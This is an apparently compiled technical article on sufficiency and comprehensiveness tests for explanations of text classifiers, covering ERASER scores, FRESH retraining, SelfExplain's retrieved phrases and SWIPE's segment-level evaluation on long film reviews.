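# Sufficiency tests for text explanations: training a classifier only on the selected segments

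## What does a sufficiency test ask of an explanation?

Text classification is the task of sorting documents into a fixed set of categories. For example, film reviews can be sorted into "positive" and "negative", news articles into "world" and "business", and hospital discharge summaries by whether they mention diabetes. A classifier is a program that learns to do this from a training set of documents already marked with the right categories, called gold labels. Researchers then run the classifier on held-out documents, which were not used in training, and report its accuracy, which is the share of documents on which its output matches the gold label.

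Accuracy doesn't show how a classifier gets its answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. They found that words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", drove one of its predictions. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that couldn't be detected from its accuracy.

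An explanation of a text classifier's decision is often a selection of a few words, sentences or longer passages that the classifier supposedly relied on. Much of the literature calls this selection a "rationale" or "highlight". A sufficiency test hides the rest of the document and checks whether the selection alone still leads to the label. The test can involve two classifiers. The explained model is the one whose decisions the explanation should account for. The evaluator receives only the selection, and its predictions determine the test score. The two may be the same program or different ones, and the meaning of a result depends heavily on which.

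### Where selections come from

Most methods select words in two steps. A feature attribution method scores each word by its importance to the prediction, and a cut-off rule then keeps the highest-scoring words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label, keep as many words as the annotators marked on average in each dataset. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, also tried keeping the unbroken stretch of a fixed length with the highest total score. Such a stretch is a segment, and so is a sentence or a turn in a dialogue. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give a reason to prefer segments to isolated words. The word "good" pushes a prediction one way by itself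 and another way after "not", and a reader who sees only "good" can't tell whether "not" came before it.

The importance numbers often come from attention weights. Inside many neural classifiers each word becomes a vector, a list of numbers *h*ᵢ. To reach one decision the network has to merge these vectors, and an attention layer does it by computing a raw score *e*ᵢ for each word and turning the scores into weights:

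αᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₖ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted sum Σ αᵢ*h*ᵢ. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, show why a heatmap of the weights may not explain the prediction. In a negative film review with the words "what a waste of time", the heatmap highlighted "waste". They then constructed a very different set of weights that emphasized words like "was", and the classifier's output stayed at 0.01, on a scale where values near 0 mean "negative". DeYoung and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that each *h*ᵢ already includes information from the surrounding words, so a large weight at the position of "waste" doesn't apply only to that word.

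Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights inside trained classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to what matters. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, recount a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation and proposed tests for when it can serve as one.

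LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, needs no access to the explained model's internals. It makes many copies of one document with words deleted at random, runs the explained model on each copy and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model, which adds up one weight for each word still present, to reproduce those outputs. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, and a cap limits how many words may have a weight. The words with large weights become the selection. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the explained model is strongly non-linear even near this one document, no linear model will describe it well.

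### Faithful or merely convincing

Attention and LIME can select different segments for the same prediction, and both selections may look sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. The paper's example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

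An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't help either, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

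So researchers rely on indirect tests. Sun (2026) names sufficiency and its companion, comprehensiveness, as the common tests for selections in her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. She regards them as specific diagnostic tests, to be considered alongside other properties of an explanation.

### Short, coherent and enough

Researchers first used selected text to train better classifiers. In 2007 Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko did this with passages that annotators had marked as reasons for a label. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted a model to find such passages without marked examples, so they had to define a good passage. They required the selection to be short, coherent (phrases instead of scattered words) and sufficient, meaning that it can replace the full text when the model makes its prediction.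 For example, if a model predicts five stars for the look of a beer, the selection could be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from the review.

Lei and colleagues trained two networks together, one to select words and one to predict the rating from the selected words. Training minimised the sum

(prediction from selection − gold rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected text)

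where λ₁ and λ₂ set the price of length and of fragmentation. On the look of the beer, 96% of the words selected by their best version fell in sentences that annotators had tagged as being about appearance, against 81% for an attention-based selection and 38% for a simpler linear classifier. That is agreement with people, so it speaks to plausibility. On sufficiency itself, they found that the rating error from a few selected words came close to the error from the full text.

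A selection can satisfy all this and still omit most of the evidence. If a review condemns the acting, the script and the music in turn, the sentence about the acting is enough to predict "negative". Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, therefore also asked that nothing useful be left behind. Write *X* for the document, *Y* for its label, *R* for the selection and *R*ᶜ for everything outside it. Their conditions are then:

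- **Sufficiency:** p(*Y* | *R*) = p(*Y* | *X*). The label is exactly as predictable from the selection as from the document.
- **Comprehensiveness:** H(*Y* | *R*ᶜ) ≥ H(*Y* | *R*) + *h*. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *h* is a constant. The leftovers must leave more doubt about the label than the selection does, by at least the margin *h*.
- **Compactness:** an upper limit on the number of selected words, and another on the number of switches.

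To enforce comprehensiveness, they added a third network trained to predict the label from the unselected text, and trained the selecting network to make it fail. They also wanted to prevent encoding, where the choice of words reveals the label regardless of what the words mean.

### One word, three questions

"Enough to predict the label" is ambiguous, even in Lei and colleagues' paper. They write that the selection should lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text, but their training formula compares the prediction with the gold rating. The difference hardly matters for a system that selects and predicts in one go, but it matters a good deal when the selection is supposed to explain some other classifier.

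A sufficiency test checks whether the model being explained makes the same prediction from the selected segments alone as it does from the full text. The test doesn't use the gold label, so if the model misclassifies a sarcastic review as positive, a good selection is one that it also classifies as positive.

The retrained sufficiency test measures whether a newly trained classifier can recover the gold label from the selection. This is closer to the definition in Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, where a rationale must be short and must permit a *correct* prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using gold labels in any test of faithfulness, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and a test that rewards the right answer tends to measure what people think the model should have done.

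Jain and colleagues tested whether people could classify documents from the selected segments alone, and treated the outcome as evidence on plausibility. Forward simulation, a related experiment, gives people the whole input plus the explanation and asks them to guess the model's decision, whether or not that decision is correct.

The newsgroup classifier shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the selection for some post is the single word "Posting". The explained model would probably still predict "atheism". A new classifier trained on selections like this one would probably learn to do the same, because the word predicts the label in that dataset. A person who saw only that word would have no idea which label was correct.

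### The two ERASER scores, worked on one review

DeYoung and colleagues turned the question about the explained model into a subtraction. Let *f* be the explained model's confidence, between 0 and 1, in the class it predicted for the full document *x*. That class stays fixed even if the model would prefer another one on the shortened text. Then

sufficiency score = *f*(*x*) − *f*(selection)

comprehensiveness score = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without selection)

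Both scores are computed with the explained model itself, without retraining. A good selection has a *low* sufficiency score, because the model loses little confidence when the rest of the text is removed, and a *high* comprehensiveness score, because the model loses a lot of confidence when the selection is removed.

In this example, the explained model classifies the review "The photography is lovely, but the plot is dull and the jokes are flat" as negative with confidence 0.90. All the confidences in the table are invented.

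| Selection | *f*(selection) | Sufficiency score | *f*(*x* without selection) | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the plot is dull" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| "the plot is dull and the jokes are flat" | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| "The photography is lovely" | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | −0.07 |

"The plot is dull" is nearly enough for the prediction by itself, but removing it lowers the model's confidence only a little because the flat jokes remain. It is therefore sufficient but far from comprehensive. With both complaints selected, the sufficiency score drops below zero because the model is more confident without the compliment to the photography. The photography clause fails on both scores, and its comprehensiveness score is negative because removing it makes the model more confident in "negative". Negative sufficiency scores also occur with real classifiers. In *Learning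 from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) show a film review snippet for which the probability of "positive" rises when the model gets only the words "the greatest family-oriented".

DeYoung and colleagues report scores for film reviews, averaged over selections of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The sufficiency score was 0.093 for LIME, 0.097 for attention and 0.330 for words in random order. The comprehensiveness score was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random order.

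Papers differ in how they write the subtraction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the original formula, then reverses it to *f*(selection) − *f*(*x*) in a table that lines up eight criteria so that higher always means better. Kamp and colleagues keep the original sign but use the model's confidence in the gold label instead of the predicted class. With two classes, this flips the sign of the score on every document that the model gets wrong. Suppose the reviewer went on to recommend the film, so that the gold label is "positive". The model's confidence in "positive" is 0.10 on the full review and 0.15 on "the plot is dull", so the sufficiency score is −0.05 instead of 0.05.

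The two scores can also rank selections differently. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a small artificial model that reads four features and, after rescaling, has a confidence of 1.00 on the full input. Keeping only one pair of features gives a confidence of 0.35, and removing that pair leaves 0.25. Keeping only another pair gives 0.30, and removing it leaves 0.05. The first pair therefore scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. Both scores are calculated correctly, but sufficiency tests whether the selected words are enough for the prediction, while comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. An evaluator has to decide which of these claims to test.

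The retrained sufficiency test does not use *f* to compute the score. The tester collects selections for a whole dataset, trains a new evaluator to predict the gold labels from them, and reports its accuracy on selections from held-out documents. One reason to train a new model is that *f* learned from whole documents, so a document with most of its words missing is out of distribution, and this may account for some of the confidence *f* loses. The result is a percentage for the dataset. Higher is better, but the figure is only meaningful in comparison with others. Suppose the evaluator gets 880 of 1,000 held-out reviews right. If the same kind of evaluator gets 920 right when it trains on and reads whole reviews (the full-text baseline) and 700 right with random segments of equal length (the random control), then the selections hold most of the usable evidence and clearly more than random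 segments do. If the random control gets 870 right instead, the selection method is barely better than choosing segments at random.

In the earlier example, the review's author recommended the film after all, so the correct label is "positive". The ERASER scores in the table don't change, because they are based on the model's own prediction, "negative". The new evaluator also predicts "negative" from "the plot is dull", and this counts as an error even if those words are exactly what misled the explained model.

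## How is a classifier trained on the selected text alone?

The standard procedure for a retrained sufficiency test comes from FRESH, a method for building text classifiers that Jain and colleagues published in 2020. They wanted a classifier whose explanations are faithful because it receives no other text. Other researchers now use the same procedure to grade explanation methods by the accuracy of the resulting classifier. Jain and colleagues' guarantee of faithfulness applies only to the original use.

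### Selecting first, predicting afterwards

Lei and colleagues trained a selecting network and a predicting network together. This is hard because neural networks normally learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each internal number would change the error, but each word is either kept or dropped, with nothing in between. So the selecting network draws selections at random from its current probabilities, and the training program estimates a gradient from how well the predicting network does on them. These estimates are noisy, and according to Jain and colleagues, this makes results vary a lot and the settings need careful tuning.

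Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) list further problems in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. The two networks can get stuck in a bad solution. Early in training the selections are close to random, and if the predicting network adapts to them too quickly, further training does little to improve the selections. Classification also tends to get worse. On film reviews, a pair that Brinner and Zarrieß trained this way reached an F1 score (a measure of classification quality, explained below) of 0.930, against 0.965 for an ordinary classifier. On abstracts from invasion biology, the pair scored 0.753 and the ordinary classifier 0.776.

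FRESH avoids joint training by finishing the text selection before training the predicting classifier, so no error signal has to pass back through the yes-or-no selection decisions.

### The procedure

FRESH starts with a *support model*, an ordinary classifier trained on whole documents. When researchers use FRESH as a test, the support model is the model being explained. The classifier that FRESH trains at the end is the evaluator. Jain and colleagues used BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text, for both models. The procedure needs a set of labelled documents, a method for scoring tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fixed share of the text to keep, such as 20%.

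1. Train the support model on the full training documents and their gold labels.
2. Run the support model on every document and compute an importance score for each token.
3. Turn the scores into a selection, either by keeping the highest-scoring tokens (the "top *k*") or by keeping the unbroken span of the permitted length with the highest total score.
4. Optionally, train an extractor, a third model that learns to predict from the text which tokens step 3 would keep, and use its selections instead.
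5. Train a new classifier, the evaluator, on the selections and the gold labels. It never receives the rest of any document.
6. Make selections from the held-out documents in the same way, without using their gold labels. Let the evaluator classify them, and compare its answers with the gold labels.
7. Repeat with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training.

Jain and colleagues took the scores in step 2 from attention or from gradients. BERT places a marker in front of the first word and classifies the text from the vector at that position. A token's attention score is the average attention weight from the marker to that token. Its gradient score measures how much a small change in the token's vector would change the model's output.

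The two rules in step 3 can give the evaluator quite different text. For example, in the earlier 14-word review "The photography is lovely, but the plot is dull and the jokes are flat", the support model's attention scores might be 0.30 for "dull", 0.25 for "flat", 0.15 for "lovely", 0.08 for "plot", 0.07 for "jokes", 0.03 for "photography" and 0.015 for each of the other eight words. If three words may be kept, the top-*k* rule selects "lovely", "dull" and "flat". The span rule selects "plot is dull", which has a total score of 0.395, ahead of "jokes are flat" with 0.335. The top-*k* selection contains more of the high-scoring words but doesn't show what they describe, while the span makes sense to a reader but omits one of the two complaints.

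The optional extractor adds a step between the support model and the selection. It approximates the scores from the text alone, so its selections may differ from those based on the scores themselves.

### Results on five datasets

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) consists of single sentences from film reviews, and Movies consists of whole film reviews. In AgNews, the classifier sorts news articles by topic. In Evidence Inference, it predicts from a clinical trial report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change some outcome. In MultiRC, it predicts whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct.

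They reported macro F1 over five seeds. For each category, precision *P* is the share of documents assigned to the category that belong there, and recall *R* is the share of the category's documents that the classifier finds. Then F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and macro F1 is the plain average over the categories. Macro F1 penalizes a classifier that ignores a rare category. If 90 of 100 documents are negative and a classifier labels every document negative, its accuracy is 90%, but its macro F1 is only about 0.47.

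With selections based on attention, the main results were:

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Macro F1 on selections | Macro F1 on full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Movies | 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The percentages correspond to very different amounts of text. An SST sentence averages about 19 words, so the evaluator receives about four. Thirty percent of a full film review is still a substantial text, and reviewers usually state their opinion more than once. This makes the near-perfect result on Movies less impressive than it looks, and perhaps makes the SST result more impressive.

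The comparison with jointly trained systems on SST was as follows, again as macro F1 and with 20% of the text:

| System | Continuous span | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method, jointly trained | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Bastings, Aziz and Titov's method, jointly trained | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| FRESH with gradient scores | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| FRESH with attention scores | 0.81 | 0.81 |

FRESH clearly beats both older systems here when it uses attention scores, but it does slightly worse than Lei and colleagues' method when it uses gradient scores. Separate training therefore isn't enough to beat both systems, and the choice of score matters at least as much.

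Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, repeated the SST experiment with BERT and 20% of the text. The evaluator scored 0.811 on text selected by attention and 0.901 on full text, almost exactly the original figures. When they selected text by scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, the score rose to 0.877. So most of the gap between attention and full text on SST came from which four words were chosen, not from the limit of four words.

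### What the guarantee covers

If *R*(*x*) is the selection from document *x* and *E* is the evaluator, the system's answer is *E*(*R*(*x*)). When two documents lead to the same selection, *E* must give both the same answer, however much the rest of their text differs. This is what "faithful by construction" means in FRESH. It holds for every document, including those that *E* gets wrong, and no experiment is needed to establish it. As Jain and colleagues point out, it also holds if *E* is an arbitrarily complex network, because it depends only on what *E* receives.

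The guarantee doesn't cover which of the selected words *E* uses. If *E* receives "lovely dull flat" and predicts "negative", it may have used all three words or only "dull". Text outside the selection can also affect the prediction indirectly, because the support model used the whole document to score the tokens.

The construction guarantees nothing about the support model. Jain and colleagues accept any importance scores and say that the scores need not be faithful to the model that produced them. For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on the header word "Posting", but its attention weights might have been largest on "God" and "church". FRESH would then pass those two words to a new classifier, which could learn to separate the newsgroups quite well with them. The selection would faithfully explain the new classifier's answers but hide the old classifier's reliance on "Posting".

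Jain and colleagues do not consider this a defect, since they use the support model only to find useful text. A hospital that adopted FRESH would use *E* to make decisions, and the passage highlighted beside each decision would be the only passage *E* had received. It would be a mistake for the hospital to keep using the support model instead and present *E*'s good results as evidence that the highlighted passages explain the support model's decisions.

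Brinner and Zarrieß took the opposite approach in their 2025 system. One model classifies the full text and, in the same pass, gives each token a score for every category. Training improves the scores by blanking out parts of the text and checking how the model's classification changes, but it doesn't teach the model to classify these altered texts. They want the selection to explain the decision, not determine it. Their classifier keeps its accuracy, with an F1 of 0.975 on the film reviews. But they lose the structural guarantee because the classifier can use any word in the document, so the faithfulness of its selections has to be measured. Their average sufficiency score, where lower is better, was excellent on film reviews (−0.029) and weaker on the biology abstracts (0.088), where integrated gradients, an attribution method, scored 0.030.

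### From building a model to scoring an explanation

To use FRESH as a score, the experimenter follows the same procedure but keeps the type of evaluator and the share of text constant, changes the explanation method, and compares the results. According to Chrysostomou and Aletras, if a classifier trained on one method's selections predicts better than a classifier trained on another's, the first method's selections are better. This use of FRESH had become routine by 2023. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), Li, He and colleagues used FRESH to evaluate five attribution methods on six datasets.

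Li and colleagues also changed how they trained the support model, to make it less sensitive to small changes in the input and to bring its attention closer to its attribution scores. The attribution method DeepLift, itself unchanged, then reached 0.971 on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, up from 0.936 with an ordinary support model. A FRESH score therefore depends on the support model, scoring method, cut-off rule and evaluator, and it is informative about the scoring method only if the other three stay fixed.

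The same test works on selections made by people. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) reports an experiment on classifying medical reports by the site of a primary cancer. The researchers trained one classifier on the passages that annotators had marked, another on full reports and a third on everything except the marked passages. The classifier trained on the marked passages did far worse than the other two. This didn't surprise the researchers, because the marked passages covered only about 4% of the text on average and many were a few words long. A low score can mean that the annotators chose badly or that they marked very little, and only a comparison with randomly selected text of the same length can distinguish the two.

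### SelfExplain and the phrases from elsewhere

Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to use FRESH as a score in *SELFEXPLAIN*. SelfExplain is a text classifier with two additional layers that each produce phrases as explanations.

The local layer uses phrases from the input. It splits the sentence grammatically into phrases and represents each by the average of its word vectors. For each phrase it subtracts the vector of the whole sentence from the phrase's vector, and treats the result as standing for the input without that phrase. The relevance of the phrase is then

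relevance = score of the predicted class for the whole sentence − score of that class without the phrase

The global layer uses phrases from the training set. It keeps a store of every phrase in the training sentences and retrieves those whose vectors are most similar to the vector of the new sentence. That sentence vector is also the one from which SelfExplain makes its prediction. Training minimises

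ℒ = ℒ(label) + α ℒ(global) + β ℒ(local)

where all three terms measure errors on the gold label, and α and β set the weight of the two explanation layers. Both layers thus learn to be good at predicting the label.

Rajagopal and colleagues then trained a BERT evaluator on the explanations alone, which were limited to two phrases per sentence and 20% of the input length. On SST, the evaluator scored 0.84 with phrases from the input and 0.93 with phrases from the training set. The score for the full text was 0.90. They concluded that SelfExplain's explanations were more sufficient than those of earlier methods.

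The local phrases scored 0.84 and attention scored 0.81, but this difference is hard to interpret. Rajagopal and colleagues label the older methods' scores as accuracy, but the numbers are identical to the macro F1 scores from the FRESH experiments. SelfExplain also uses RoBERTa or XLNet, which are newer language models than the BERT used to score tokens in FRESH, and a stronger support model can select better words regardless of the explanation method.

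A more basic problem is that FRESH checks the evaluator's answers only against gold labels, not against the original model's predictions. Rajagopal and colleagues nevertheless write that high accuracy indicates an explanation's ability to "recover the original model prediction". They use FRESH to score explanations rather than to build classifiers, and they treat a guarantee about the evaluator as a claim about the explained model.

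The retrieved phrases' score of 0.93 shows the problem clearly. Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that these phrases beat the full text because they help to disambiguate it, but their own examples make that hard to believe. For "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", SelfExplain retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". For "very bad", it retrieved "held my interest" and "intriguing, observant". It retrieved "feel like you ate a reeses without the peanut butter" for both a sentence praising a film that "offers much to enjoy" and one saying a film is impossible to look away from.

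A retrained evaluator can do well even with phrases like these. If the global layer regularly retrieves the complaint about peanut butter for favourable sentences, the evaluator learns to associate that phrase with "positive", whatever the phrase means. Other results fit this interpretation. The global layer's predictions agreed completely with those of SelfExplain's main output layer (an F1 of 100%), and the evaluator's 0.93 is close to SelfExplain's own accuracy on SST, about 94% to 95%. The simplest explanation is that the evaluator recovers SelfExplain's predictions from the retrieved phrases.

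A system could give the single word "positive" or "negative", matching its own prediction, as its explanation instead of phrases. An evaluator trained on these explanations would be exactly as accurate as the system. If the system is right 95% of the time, its explanations score 0.95 and beat the full text on SST, but a reader would not learn from them which words in the review led to the prediction.

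Text from outside the input can't show which part of the input a model used. Saying that a model used part of a sentence makes a claim about that part, for example that the prediction would change without it. Rajagopal and colleagues tested this for the local phrases by deleting the highest-ranked ones from 50 sentences, which lowered the accuracy of SelfExplain's classifier by about 14%. A retrieved phrase such as "tumble weed" can't be tested this way or given a comprehensiveness score, because it isn't in the sentence and so can't be removed.

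Retrieved phrases may still be useful for showing which training phrases the model places close to a new sentence. Rajagopal and colleagues call these phrases "influential", but they define influence as similarity between vectors. This similarity does not show whether the model would have predicted differently without those phrases in its training data.

### Scores above the full text

Rajagopal and colleagues remark that researchers often treat the full-text score as an upper bound for selections. Selections taken entirely from the input can also exceed it. Li and colleagues scored 0.971 on Yelp with 10% of the text, slightly higher than the 0.969 an ordinary classifier scored on full reviews.

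*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) uses a deliberately weak classifier, a linear model that adds up word weights and ignores word order. On IMDB film reviews, it got 88.96% of the labels right when given the full text and 89.46% when given only the ten words that received the most attention from a stronger network. The stronger network had processed each review in order, and selecting those words had already done part of the classification. Full-text accuracy is therefore a useful reference point but not an upper limit, and a score above it is a reason to examine how the words were selected.

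Treviso and Martins designed their test from the start to score explanations, and it suits that purpose better than FRESH does, partly because its evaluator is simple. They call the evaluator a "layperson" and keep it simple because a powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. The same concern applies to BERT, the usual evaluator in FRESH. The drawback of a simple evaluator is that a selection scores no higher for keeping "not" next to "good".

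The second difference is the target. Treviso and Martins count a success when the layperson's answer matches the prediction of the explained model *C*, whether or not that prediction is correct. Over *N* documents,

communication success rate = (1/*N*) × number of documents where *L*(selection) = *C*(document)

with *L* for the layperson. They report this rate beside the ordinary accuracy on gold labels. With ten attended words per Yelp review, the layperson matched the explained model on 81.00% of the reviews but the gold label on only 70.18%. The explained model itself was right on just 75.80%, and many of the matches reproduced its mistakes. Matching a model's answers still doesn't prove that the model used the selected words, but at least the score is about that model.

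Chrysostomou and Aletras checked whether the FRESH score agrees with scores computed on the explained model itself. They expected attribution methods with good sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores to produce good training material for a new classifier. Of the 36 rank correlations they computed, only 4 were statistically significant. Each correlation compared five attribution methods, so only very close agreement could have reached significance, and the lack of significance is weak evidence by itself. But the correlations with sufficiency also differed widely between datasets, from 0.97 on SST to −0.11 on reviews of digital music. Kamp and colleagues tested the related hypothesis that selections with good sufficiency scores help improve a classifier, and their results didn't confirm it.

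The two tests disagree most clearly on Amazon reviews of pantry products. Chrysostomou and Aletras rescaled the sufficiency score so that a higher value means the selected text better sustains the explained model's prediction, and averaged it over several selection lengths. DeepLift's selections scored 0.19, below random tokens at 0.25 and attention's selections at 0.36. Yet when they trained new classifiers on 20% of the text, DeepLift's selections gave a macro F1 of 0.672, compared with 0.626 for attention's. Training on the full reviews gave 0.702. The new classifier had learned to use fragments that, on their own, did little to sustain the explained model's prediction.

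## What do comparisons with random selection, attention and LIME show?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multidimensional Perceptron for Efficient and Explainable Long Text Classification*, ran the retrained sufficiency test on long film reviews. They cut each review into segments and picked one using their own text classifier, SWIPE (Segment-aWare multIdimensional PErceptron), attention, LIME or random choice. They then trained a new classifier on each method's picks. The classifier trained on SWIPE's picks performed best, and the one trained on LIME's did hardly better than the one trained on random picks. SWIPE, attention and LIME each explained a different model, so the results do not directly rank the explanation methods.

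### How SWIPE scores a segment

BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, which is too few for many documents. A common workaround is to cut the document into segments, have BERT turn each segment into a vector, and merge the vectors with an attention layer. SWIPE drops the attention layer and gives every segment its own score for every label. If *s*ₖ is the vector of segment *k*, its score for label *i* is

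*z*ᵢₖ = *w*ᵢ · *s*ₖ + *b*ᵢ

where the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b*ᵢ are the same for all segments. SWIPE then pools these scores into one score *y*ᵢ for the document:

max pooling: *y*ᵢ = maxₖ *z*ᵢₖ

sum pooling: *y*ᵢ = Σₖ *z*ᵢₖ

The document receives label *i* if *y*ᵢ is above zero, and a segment receives it if *z*ᵢₖ is above zero. Suppose the three segments of a review score 1.2, −0.8 and −0.9 for "negative". Max pooling gives 1.2, so the review receives the label because of a single segment. Sum pooling gives −0.5, so the review does not receive the label.

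Wang and colleagues defend the segment scores as explanations by comparing two documents. Document A consists of segments *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and has the label. Document B consists of *a*, *b*, *d* and *f* and doesn't have it. Under max pooling, every segment of B must score below zero, so only *c* can have raised A's score above zero. The argument for sum pooling is similar. If removing one segment takes the total from above zero to below it, that segment's score was positive. But the total also depends on the other segments, so a reader who sees only that one is missing their contributions.

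Both arguments assume that a segment has the same score wherever it appears. This is true when BERT encodes each segment separately, but not in the SWIPE variants with two additional neural layers that let the segment vectors influence one another. Wang and colleagues also tried encoding the whole document at once and scoring single tokens. The token scores no longer explained anything, because BERT had made the token vectors too similar. Classification was still as accurate as before, so accuracy can't be used to detect when a classifier's explanations stop working.

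SWIPE's segment scores were checked on MultiWOZ 2.2, a dataset of dialogues in which annotators labelled the key turns. Each dialogue's labels are the combined labels of its key turns. SWIPE learned only from the dialogue labels, then labelled the individual turns. The scores below are micro F1, which pools all the decisions before computing precision and recall.

| Method | Micro F1 on turns |
|---|---|
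| BERT trained on labelled turns | 85.55 |
| SWIPE, sum pooling with gate and extra layers | 81.33 |
| SWIPE, sum pooling | 80.01 |
| SWIPE, max pooling | 73.99 |
| SWIPE, sum pooling with extra layers | 67.89 |
| BERT with attention | 62.38 |

The gate is a factor between 0 and 1 that controls how much each segment counts in the pooling. SWIPE's best variant comes within about four points of a model trained on turn labels. Max pooling probably does worse because training adjusts only the highest-scoring turn. If a customer asks about restaurants twice, the second request can score below zero without affecting the dialogue's label.

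Attention came last, but that result is weaker evidence. An ordinary attention weight measures how much a turn counts, not which label it supports, so Wang and colleagues had to choose a cut-off to convert attention scores into labels. A correct label for a turn also doesn't prove that the turn mattered to the model, which may have based its decision about the dialogue mostly on another turn with the same label.

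### One segment of 64 tokens

For the sufficiency test, Wang and colleagues collected the IMDB film reviews longer than 500 words. This dataset, IMDB Long, has 1,815 reviews for training, 203 for tuning and 1,885 for testing. The reviews average 689 words, so a 64-token segment is less than a tenth of the average review. The evaluator was fastText, a small classifier that averages the vectors of its input words and applies a linear rule to the result, so it makes little use of word order.

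The last column below, calculated from the accuracies, shows what share of the gap between a random segment and the full text each method closes.

| Text the evaluator received | Accuracy (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random segment | 64.35 | 0% |
| Segment chosen with LIME | 64.88 | 3% |
| Segment chosen by attention | 77.24 | 71% |
| Segment chosen by SWIPE | 81.75 | 96% |
| Full text | 82.44 | 100% |

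The four methods finished in the same order at the three longer segment lengths that Wang and colleagues tried.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* reviews is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.1 points for the random segments and 0.9 points for SWIPE. LIME leads random selection by 0.53 points, or about ten reviews. Because both evaluators classified the same reviews, the best comparison uses only the reviews that exactly one of them got right. A lead of ten is statistically significant only if there are at most 26 such reviews. There are almost certainly many more, because the two evaluators mostly receive different segments and are each wrong a third of the time. The test therefore doesn't show a difference between LIME's segments and random ones.

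The 13-review difference between SWIPE and the full text is probably also too small to matter. SWIPE leads attention by about 85 reviews, more than three times the standard error of that difference, and attention leads LIME by even more, so both of these differences are real, whatever their cause.

The full-text baseline also needs care, because fastText's accuracy of 82.44% is well below the 90.19% that BERT with SWIPE and max pooling achieved on the full text of the same reviews. SWIPE's segments may therefore score close to the full text because they contain nearly all the evidence, or because fastText can't use the rest. Repeating the test with BERT as the evaluator would help to decide between these explanations. There is some reason to suspect fastText, since the weak evaluator of Treviso and Martins also gained nothing from the rest of the review.

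### LIME explained a random forest

Wang and colleagues applied LIME to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than to SWIPE or any other neural network. They used LIME to identify six keywords in each review, then selected the segment containing the most keywords. They had tried every number of keywords from one to ten and kept six because it worked best, which gave LIME some help.

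Counting keywords ignores LIME's weights. Suppose one segment contains "dreadful", with a weight of 0.40, and another contains "minutes" and "scene", with weights of 0.03 and 0.02. Counting picks the second segment, whereas adding up the weights, as FRESH does when choosing a span, would pick the first. Ties are also likely when six keywords are spread over a dozen segments. LIME's 64.88% may therefore be due to LIME, the random forest or the counting rule.

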